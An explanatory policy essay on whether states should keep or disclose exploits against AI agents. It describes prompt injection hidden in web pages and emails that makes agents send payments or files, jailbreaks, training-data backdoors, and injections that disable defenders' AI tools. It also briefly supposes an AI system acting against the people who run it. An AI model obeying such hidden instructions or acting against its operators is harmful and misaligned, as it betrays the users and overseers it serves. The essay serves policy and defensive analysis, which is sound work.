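# Should states stockpile or disclose exploits against frontier AI agents?

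## What an exploit against an AI agent is, and what a state can do with one

Most software contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner or developer forbids. A government that finds a flaw can tell the product's maker, who then repairs it for everybody, or keep it secret and use it for spying and attack. Intelligence agencies have faced this choice over phones, browsers and operating systems for years. They now also face it over AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, files or accounts so they can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent exploit targets an agent's model, its safeguards or the software around it. Frontier agents are those that run on the most capable models of the day.

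### How an agent works

An AI agent might handle the mail and calendar of a small office. Its core is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The developer gives the model standing instructions (for example, that it serves this office and should be brief), and the user adds a request, such as finding a time for a meeting. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it writes a command, which the surrounding software runs using one of the agent's tools. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the meeting is in the calendar. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks or start other agents to do parts of the work.

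The agent's permissions determine which mailboxes it may open and whether it may send mail or only draft it. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some add a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that look dangerous. Roughly speaking, permissions protect the mailbox's owner while safeguards protect everyone else, and a state might want to get past either.

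In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the American standards agency NIST (2025) points out that models receive data and instructions through the same channel. This explains much of agents' vulnerability, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and an email from a stranger all arrive as text in one input, and the model has to determine from the text itself which parts to follow.

### Where an attacker can get in

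In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might get a film review from a cooking assistant restricted to recipes by asking for a scene in which a chef reviews a film over dinner. NIST describes two common routes. The first exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, as in the chef example. The second puts the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which work for few kinds of request, to universal ones, which work for many. Some also transfer, so a method developed on a freely downloadable model succeeds against a closed one. Jailbreaking an agent can give the attacker more than forbidden text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026)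 notes that a successful jailbreak opens up the agent's tools for the rest of the session.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A harmless example would be a recipe page with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reading it to end its summary with the word "pineapple". Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

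Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body for cyber defence, thinks it is misleading to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, the attacker types a command into a field meant for data, and programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current defences try to impose this separation on a technology that has no distinction between instructions and data, and that a language model is better understood as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the attacker and is tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quoted the NCSC's warning that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk". It also reported that the author of one proposed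 fix conceded it would severely limit what agents can do.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. An attacker who can slip documents into the training data can change how the finished model behaves or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off behaviour the attacker chose. A harmless backdoor might make a model answer in rhyme whenever a question contains an invented word. The NIST taxonomy warns that a trigger word could also work as a universal jailbreak. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive later training, including safety training. Poisoning is hard because the attacker needs some control over what the model learns from, but it has happened. In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after users poisoned it in less than a day. The important difference for a state is that it can create a backdoor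 itself rather than having to find an existing flaw.

Finally, the software around the model can have ordinary bugs. For example, a calendar tool might show a colleague's appointments to anyone who changes one digit in a request. These bugs aren't specific to AI, and the maker fixes them by correcting the code.

The other three kinds are harder to repair, which affects the case for disclosing them. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND, distinguishes 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. Most arise from how models learn rather than from coding mistakes, and many can be only partly patched. Some can persist from one version of a model to the next.

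A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the maker of the product, so no repair exists. A developer today knows that its agent is open to prompt injection in general but may not know the particular wording that works, and in that narrower sense an agent exploit can be a zero-day. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether researchers who find an "AI 0-day" should warn the affected parties before they publish, and what the equivalent of a patch would be. They also asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until somebody proves them secure, which might make private warnings unnecessary.

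### Four uses for a state

NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups (privacy, integrity, misuse and availability), and the goals a state might have for an agent exploit fit the same groups.

A state with an exploit against an agent can read what the agent can read. If the agent has access to a minister's mail, a well-placed injection might get it to send out copies. An attacker can also use the agent's instructions to learn which tools it has and what rules it works under. In a commercial case reported in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company used prompts to ask agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop. The technique would work equally well for a state.

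An exploit can turn an agent against its operator. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes two scenarios. In the first, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record. In the second, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, a member of staff who secretly works for someone else.

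A state can also use an exploit to unlock capabilities that the developer has restricted. Unlike the first two uses, this one needs no victim. The state opens an account, jailbreaks the model and asks for help with hacking or weapons work that the developer withholds from customers. A universal jailbreak could be valuable to a state that has neither strong models of its own nor an arrangement with the developer, but a state with either gains little. Governments also worry that their enemies might hold such an exploit. The American government's response in 2026 to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shows how seriously a government can take that risk.

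A state can also use an exploit to disable an agent. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a Russia-aligned hacking group that put a prompt injection into a malicious script to interfere with the AI tools that defenders use to examine such code. The mention of nuclear weapons probably triggers the model's safeguards, so the model refuses to continue the analysis. "Russia-aligned" is a judgement about whose interests the group serves, and does not prove that Moscow ordered the attack. A cruder way to disable an agent is to feed it input that uses up its computing power, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list as a sponge attack.

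Intelligence services have good reason to take an interest in these exploits. An agent needs access to many things to be useful, so whoever controls it gets the mail, the files and the authority to act on them in a single step. The five countries' agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Many products are built on the same few models, so one flaw in a model may expose many targets.

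Agent exploits have limits, however. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access, and an attacker can steal much less from an organisation that follows this advice. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, recommends narrow permissions, sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which the agent's mistakes do no damage outside) and human confirmation before sensitive actions. An agent exploit is also less dependable than many software exploits. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different days, and a developer that hosts its own model can change it overnight and unknowingly break an exploit.

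### What a state can do with an exploit once it has one

The options are not exclusive, and a state may well move from one to another over time.

- It can retain the exploit. Retention is a state's decision to keep a flaw secret for its own use.
- It can tell the developer privately. Usually this is the first step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public only after time for a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's, allows 90 days.
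- It can share the exploit with allies or a closed group. Brundage and colleagues raised this in 2018 as a possible model for sensitive AI research, with access only for organisations that meet certain standards of security and ethics.
- It can publish at once, which warns every user and equips every attacker on the same day.
- It can buy more. Brokers are firms that buy exploits from researchers and sell them, mostly to governments.

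A government that decides case by case whether to disclose or keep a flaw needs a procedure, such as an equities review, which weighs the uses of a secret flaw against the harm of leaving it unfixed. The American review is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

Any such review depends largely on two ideas, rediscovery and NOBUS. Rediscovery is the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. The more common it is, the more a state that keeps a flaw secret exposes its own citizens to attackers it cannot see. NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the judgement that only one's own agency could exploit a flaw. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that still takes four acres of supercomputers to use. Few agent exploits are that hard to use. A jailbreak is text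 that anyone with an account can type. A backdoor that the agency planted itself might qualify as NOBUS, since outsiders are unlikely to guess the trigger. An attack that took enormous computation to find might also qualify, although the finished text is easy to copy.

Stockpiles are secret, so outsiders have very little evidence about them. Defense One (2026), an outlet that covers the American military, writes that agencies are "already known to stockpile hacking exploits for future use", but it gives no numbers and does not single out AI agents. The evidence about agents comes from detected attacks, such as the UAC-0099 script, and from what agencies publish about defence. The NSA co-wrote the five-country guidance, so its staff clearly understand how to attack an agent, but that doesn't show that the NSA holds a stock of working exploits. Services that collect exploits for phones are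 probably interested in agents too, but that is an inference from motive, and it doesn't show how many such exploits any state holds or how good they are.

There are two opposed answers to what states should do. One is that a state should keep at least its best agent exploits. Rival governments are putting agents to work, and a flaw in one may be the only way to read what it reads or to stop it in a crisis. Disclosing the flaw can permanently remove that ability, and only the disclosing state gives anything up, since rivals will go on collecting exploits. Disclosure may not improve safety much either, because the developer often cannot fully repair the flaw and the explanation may help the next attacker. And if an AI system one day acts against the people who run it, a government may be glad to have a working way to disable it.

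The other answer is that a state should tell the developer about every agent exploit it finds. The model behind a rival's agents may also run in the state's own hospitals, banks and ministries, so leaving a flaw unrepaired would expose them too. The state cannot know who else has found the flaw, and a method that fits into a few paragraphs of text is easy to steal. If an exploit gets a model to help with weapons or large-scale hacking, a leak endangers people everywhere and cannot be undone. Even a partial repair makes attacks harder, and the developer of a hosted model can deliver one to all its customers at once if it knows about the flaw.

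## EternalBlue: what happened when a state kept a software exploit

EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, is the best-documented case of a state keeping an exploit and then losing it. The agency used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 an unknown group published it, and by the end of June other governments' hackers had used it in attacks that cost billions of dollars.

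### From secret tool to worm

Windows computers share files and printers through a protocol called SMB (Server Message Block). An old version of Microsoft's SMB software miscalculated how much memory it needed to convert a list of file attributes from one format to another. An attacker could send a message that made the list overflow into neighbouring memory, and could shape the overflow so that the computer ran the attacker's code with full control of the machine. This is called remote code execution. The attacker needed network access to the machine but no password, and nobody had to click on anything.

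In May 2017, Nakashima and Timberg of The Washington Post reported, based on interviews with former officials, that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One former employee called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions sometimes crashed the target's computer, which might have alerted its owner. Officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft, but decided to keep it secret.

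In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. Their first release contained attacks on firewalls but not EternalBlue. According to Nakashima and Timberg, the NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Exactly one month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and several other Windows exploits.

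WannaCry followed on 12 May. It was ransomware, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. It was also a worm, and used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that the worm checked before running, which made most new copies shut down. Otherwise it would probably have spread further. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they cancelled some 19,000 appointments. The health department later put its own costs at 92 million pounds. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from several hundred million dollars to four billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

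NotPetya struck on 27 June. The attackers, whom both governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company's network, it spread using two NSA exploits, including EternalBlue, and passwords taken from the memory of infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to 300 million dollars, and the White House estimated total damage at more than 10 billion.

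These totals are rough, and the NSA should not be blamed for all of the damage. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach machines that already had the patch, so some of the damage would have happened without EternalBlue. Destructive worms also don't require a leak from an intelligence agency. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost more than 250 billion dollars in today's money. One of them, SQL Slammer, infected nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes.

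### Was the NSA wrong to keep it?

The case for keeping EternalBlue starts with the intelligence it produced. If the former officials are right, it was among the agency's most productive tools, and for five years the public saw no harm from it. When the agency learned of the theft, it told Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the leak. On this view, the system worked, and the victims of WannaCry were people who had gone 59 days without installing a free patch.

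Critics reply that the warning came late. The Shadow Brokers had shown in August 2016, seven months before the patch, that they held NSA tools, and the agency had been weighing the danger of this flaw for years before that. Critics also point out that a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and hospitals and factories are often slow to install updates because an update can break equipment they depend on. Microsoft had stopped routine support for Windows XP in 2014 and gave the public an XP patch only after WannaCry had begun to spread. If the NSA had warned Microsoft in 2012, XP would have received the patch through its normal updates, and the slowest organisations would have had five years to install it. But XP is limited evidence for the critics' argument, because the security firm Kaspersky found that nearly all the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had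 been available since March.

A later discovery weakens the defence more. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. One tool exploited another flaw in the same SMB software, and Microsoft fixed that flaw in March 2017 too. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA had exposed some of its tools during the five years that seemed quiet. An agency that uses an exploit shows it to the target, and a capable target may be able to copy it.

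### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

A state can lose a secret exploit when someone steals it, copies it or discovers it independently. Researchers have measured only independent rediscovery at any scale, and two studies from 2017 produced different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, analyzed records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders almost never see such data, which came from a private group of exploit developers that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. They believed the collection was fairly close to what a sophisticated state might hold. For each exploit, they tried to establish whether anyone else had since made the underlying flaw public. Because some exploits were still secret when the study ended, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate lifespans when some patients are still alive.

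The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The median was about five years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of an exploit's lifespan among features such as the platform or the type of flaw. They also estimated what share of a stockpile outsiders would discover and disclose in a given period if its owner regularly removed expired exploits. The median was 5.76 per cent for a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years it was about 40 per cent.

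*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined public or semi-public records of 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported the same flaw in 340 cases, or 12.7 per cent. This rediscovery rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on only 57 flaws and patchy records. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

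An earlier version, which Herr, Schneier and Morris published in July 2017, suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the NSA had kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision corrected mistakes in the browser data and dropped that calculation, so the figure shouldn't be used.

One rate is about 6 per cent and the other about 13 mostly because the researchers studied different flaws. Herr and colleagues could count a flaw only if somebody had reported it to the maker, which favours flaws that are easy to find. Many people also hunt for flaws in Chrome and Android with similar tools, and the makers pay rewards for reports. BUSBY's developers kept what they found, and may have looked where the public hunters did not. Ablon and Bogart suggest that manual analysis finds different flaws from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software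 junk input until it crashes.

The two teams also measured different events. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which anyone else found a flaw between its first report and its patch, while Ablon and Bogart counted cases in which the public found a flaw that one private group already knew about. Herr and colleagues object that the RAND sample is small and secret, so nobody can check it, and they find a 90-day rate below 1 per cent hard to believe. But they concede that their own figures support no strong claim about an intelligence agency's stock.

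The RAND study's results are closer to Herr and colleagues' than the headline figures make them look. An average life of 6.9 years implies that around 14 per cent of exploits are publicly discovered each year, more than double the RAND study's own yearly overlap of 5.76 per cent. At least part of this gap comes from the choice of exploits. The average life is based on 127 exploits known to be either still secret or publicly discovered. The 5.76 per cent figure also covers exploits whose fate was uncertain and others that routine code changes had broken in current versions. The rate for a state's working exploits is probably between 6 and 14 per cent a year, and the top of that range overlaps with Herr and colleagues' results.

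Even this estimate is likely to be too low for a government. A foreign agency that finds the same flaw will keep quiet about it, and neither study can count such cases. Both also leave out theft, so EternalBlue would have counted as a usable, undiscovered exploit until somebody stole it. Schneier (2026) listed a possible leak of an American government tool for hacking iPhones among the news of that spring, so EternalBlue may not be the last such loss.

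### A rule for deciding

The arguments so far can be put into one inequality. It leaves out a lot, but it shows which facts would change the answer.

Suppose an exploit brings in intelligence worth v a year. Let a be the yearly chance that an adversary finds or steals it, and H the harm if that happens. Keeping the exploit then yields v − a·H in an average year. This continues until the secret ends, because the maker repairs the flaw, the code changes or someone publishes it. Let S be the yearly rate at which that happens, plus an allowance for discounting, since next year's intelligence is worth a little less than this year's. A yearly flow that ends at rate S is worth the flow divided by S, so the value of retention is:

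(v − a·H) / S

Disclosure gives up v. It also causes some one-off harm, D, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and some of them will reach unpatched machines first. In return it removes a share f of the later harm. The rest, (1 − f)·a·H a year, remains because some people never install the patch. The value of disclosure is therefore:

−D − (1 − f)·a·H / S

Retention is better when its value is the higher of the two. Multiplying both sides by S and cancelling what they share leaves the rule. Retain only if:

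v > a·f·H − D·S

The numbers below are invented for illustration, though the first row is based on evidence where possible. The 6 per cent is close to the RAND overlap rate, and the 10 billion dollars is the White House figure for NotPetya. S is 0.2 because an average life of 6.9 years means a rate of about 0.15, and discounting adds 0.05. The values of f and D are guesses. Amounts of money are in millions of US dollars.

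| Illustrative case | a | f | H | D | S | Retain only if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a system used everywhere | 6% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 260 a year |
| The same, with more frequent rediscovery | 13% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 610 a year |
| The same as the first row, but few people patch | 6% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 80 a year |
| Flaw in a niche product | 6% | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.3 a year |

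EternalBlue brought in an "unreal" haul, so it may have been worth 260 million dollars a year, about half a per cent of what Congress gave the national intelligence programme in 2017. By this rule, the NSA wasn't clearly wrong to keep it, at least at the lower rate. But a 6 per cent yearly risk becomes 27 per cent over five years, and a 13 per cent risk becomes 50 per cent. An agency should therefore redo the calculation regularly, and sooner if there are signs of theft. After August 2016, the NSA had reason to assume a much higher yearly risk than any study of rediscovery would suggest.

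In the third row, hardly anybody patches, so disclosure achieves little and the case for keeping the exploit gets stronger. The corresponding argument for EternalBlue, that WannaCry's victims would have been just as exposed after an earlier warning, is only partly convincing because f depends on how much time people have to patch. Many organisations had not installed the patch after two months, but after five years most of the vulnerable machines would have been updated or replaced.

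The rule treats D as a harm that secrecy avoids, but if the maker is eventually going to patch the flaw, secrecy only postpones the burst of attacks. The last term then shrinks to roughly D times the discount rate, which raises the first row's threshold from 260 to 290 million dollars. H also depends on whose harm the agency counts. WannaCry hit British hospitals, and NotPetya hit Ukraine and European companies. An agency that counts only damage at home will find retention much easier to justify than one that counts everybody's. The equities review, which the White House revised and published in November 2017, is supposed to settle questions of this kind.

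### What AI discovery changes

Both rediscovery studies cover a period when people found flaws slowly. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes the shift to AI search as a move from sparse to dense sampling. Human researchers examine a small part of the code, so two of them seldom find the same flaw. If AI systems can search nearly all of it, they will tend to find the same flaws.

Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the low overlap in the RAND results, either of which would support keeping a stockpile. Flaws might be so plentiful that repairing one protects nobody for long, or so well hidden that others are unlikely to find them. Dense sampling weakens both arguments, since a maker can repair hundreds of flaws at once and AI can uncover hidden ones.

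There is already evidence that makers are doing this. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws, to identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all since repaired. For comparison, Herr and colleagues' Firefox sample had 472 serious flaws from five years, though Mozilla's 271 may be less severe. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the analysis, highlights its finding that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to allow remote code execution. EternalBlue exploited a flaw of this kind, which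 agencies prize because it gives them control of a machine from a distance.

Attackers have the same AI tools. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there are "probably many more out there". The article also reported that North Korean and Chinese state hackers were experimenting with AI to exploit flaws.

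Exposing a secret exploit may also take a smaller leak than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who found that his AI agents could locate an exploit when he knew only roughly what it was about. An attacker may therefore not need to steal an agency's tool, because a careless remark about which product it attacks might be enough to find the exploit.

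When attackers use AI, a in the rule rises, and so does the amount of intelligence needed to justify keeping an exploit. When makers use AI, they repair flaws sooner, so S rises. This has little effect on the threshold but lowers the total value of every exploit. Intelligence worth v a year is worth five times v in total when S is 0.2, and twice v when S is 0.5.

Disclosure changes as well. Schneier (2026) warned in September that AI is good at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so attackers can have an exploit as soon as an update appears. Healey puts the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack at three hours, down from ten months five years ago, while organisations still take 243 days on average to patch. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a measure from the security firm Mandiant that now puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that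 attackers often exploit a flaw a week before its patch exists. D rises where patches themselves attract attacks, and slow patching keeps f low.

Together, these effects can be large. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a rises from 6 to 30 per cent, S from 0.2 to 0.5 and D from 200 million to one billion dollars, with f and H as in the first row of the table. The threshold for retention then rises from 260 million to one billion dollars a year, or to about 1.45 billion if secrecy would only postpone D. But if patching is so slow that f drops to 0.3, the one-billion-dollar threshold falls to 400 million. AI therefore strengthens the case for disclosure most in products that update themselves quickly, and much less in hospital equipment that people are afraid to update.

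Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that police and intelligence agencies turned to hacking when encryption locked them out of phones and computers, and that hacking depends on undiscovered flaws. The cryptographer Matthew Green has concluded that if companies continuously search their own products with AI, the supply of these flaws could dry up without encryption getting any stronger. Schneier expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a while and then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, but he says nobody knows how high it will go or how quickly it will fall.

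The shrinkage is likely to be uneven. Healey expects AI-driven defence to benefit mainly the best-funded organisations and the customers of large platforms. Industrial machinery, medical devices, satellites and home routers will mostly be left out. Intelligence agencies already target home routers routinely, and a state that can no longer get into a phone may still get into the router it connects to. This unevenness predates the newest models. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, exploitation of browsers fell to historical lows that year, while business technology accounted for 43 of the zero-days used in attacks, a record 48 per cent.

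*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post that followed the announcement of Mythos, raises the possibility that anyone holding a zero-day will expect it to become worthless soon and use it as widely as possible while it works. Anthropic had said that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that it would work with 40 organisations to repair them. The pressure to use exploits early could be strong. Leaving out discounting, an exploit reserved for a crisis three years away has about a 64 per cent chance of still being secret under the old rate used above, and about 26 per cent under the new one.

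The post's writer claims no substantial background in security and gives several reasons for doubt. Mythos may not find the kind of flaw that agencies value most. A very important target may be worth waiting for, even at the risk of losing the exploit. An agency that expects to have its own AI for finding flaws may also care less about its current stock. There is no public evidence yet that any agency has rushed, and one that did would risk having its tools copied, as Symantec described. An agency could instead report a flaw that will probably be repaired within the year anyway, and lose only a few months of intelligence.

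## The American equities review, applied to a flaw in an AI agent

The American equities review, the VEP, is named after the "equities", or stakes, that agencies have in whether a flaw is disclosed. For example, the NSA has a stake in an exploit that opens a foreign bank's computers, and the Treasury has a stake in the American banks that run the same software. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published the current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The charter, which does not mention AI, favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

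### How a flaw goes through the process

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Several bring their own components, such as the FBI from Justice and the NSA and Cyber Command from Defense. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, which receives submissions and keeps the records. No member specialises in AI, but Commerce could call on NIST, one of its agencies.

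An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or retaining it, which the charter calls restriction. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects has seven business days to discuss the case with the submitting agency and the secretariat. If they still disagree, the case goes to the board, which votes if it cannot reach consensus. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result before the National Security Council.

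If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, preferably within seven business days, and follows up on the repair. If the board chooses restriction, it must review the flaw again every year. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that members have one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose options between full disclosure and silence, such as circulating advice on protection without revealing the flaw, telling allied governments in secret, limiting how American agencies use the exploit, or informing the maker indirectly.

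The main exemptions from the board's review cover flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. The agency reports these to the board's chair and tells the other members only how many there are. According to Zero Day, a seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore removes from review some of the flaws that other people are most likely to hold, which should matter most in an equities review. Agencies also don't have to submit flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal funding, which would include much academic work on jailbreaks.

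The charter requires an annual report with at least an unclassified summary. Congress later passed a law requiring reports to its intelligence committees, but no other part of the process is law. A president can change the rest, although the government must tell the committees about the change. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep flaws unless there is a reason to disclose them.

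### The published figures

For years the government said only that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through the process. The first count appeared in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2025. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had decided in earlier years to keep secret.

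If the 90 per cent rate held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply about 32 new cases, of which the board kept about three secret. That would fit Healey's 2016 estimate. He had expected the NSA to hold hundreds of exploitable flaws, but concluded with "moderate confidence" from interviews, public documents and budgets that it held only dozens (Fortune, *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe*, 2016). But nobody has published the disclosure rate for 2023, and neither that rate nor the count of 39 covers flaws that skipped the review.

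The appendix also omits how serious the 39 flaws were and how long the government had kept the ten older ones. It doesn't give the number that makers repaired, because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This is a serious gap, since disclosure protects people only if the flaw is then repaired. The appendix gives no reason for the ten reversals either. If the board disclosed those flaws because somebody else had begun to exploit them, the reversals would be rare direct evidence of how often others find a government's secret flaws. Both rediscovery studies had to estimate that rate from other people's data. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies with an offensive role outvote the defensive ones.

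The review's early history is another reason to treat the 90 per cent figure with care. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally instead of bringing them to the National Security Council. The wider process became active around April 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years. ODNI denied this and revealed the existence of a review process to support its denial.

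### Britain's version

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NCSC, which is part of it, published their Equities Process in 2018. The test for keeping a flaw secret is much like the American one and requires a clear and overriding national security benefit, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes three bodies (a technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee) and a review of every decision within twelve months. The chief executive of the NCSC conducts the highest review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, so the head of a defensive organisation has the final say in Britain, whereas in Washington offensive and defensive agencies decide by vote.

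Britain also has an outside check in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence services and has had a legal duty to oversee the process since 8 December 2022. The decision-makers are a narrower group than in Washington. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that they seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. The British figures are no more informative than the American ones. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, has said that Britain releases more than 90 per cent of the flaws it finds.

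Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two grounds for secrecy: there is an overriding intelligence case, or disclosure "could reduce the security of people who use the product". The second matters for AI agents because a developer may be unable to repair a flaw that it has just learned about.

### A hidden instruction in front of the board

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a certain paragraph, hidden in an ordinary email, makes a popular office agent send files from the user's drive to an outside address. The attack works about eight times out of ten. An American company developed the agent and runs it on its own servers. The company knows about prompt injection in general but not about this wording. The NSA has not used the attack yet.

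The charter sorts the board's questions into defensive, operational, commercial and international groups but assigns them no weights. The operational group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military or cyber operations. The table lists all the questions in shortened form, with answers for this invented case.

| Group | Question for the board | Answer for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Where do people use the product, and how widely? | In offices everywhere, including American government offices |
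| Defensive | How many products or versions have the flaw? | One for certain; others built on the same model may share it |
| Defensive | Would attackers use it if they knew of it? | Yes, because it is cheap and yields files |
| Defensive | What access does an attacker need? | Only the victim's email address |
| Defensive | Is the flaw enough on its own to cause harm? | Yes, if the agent can send files without asking anyone |
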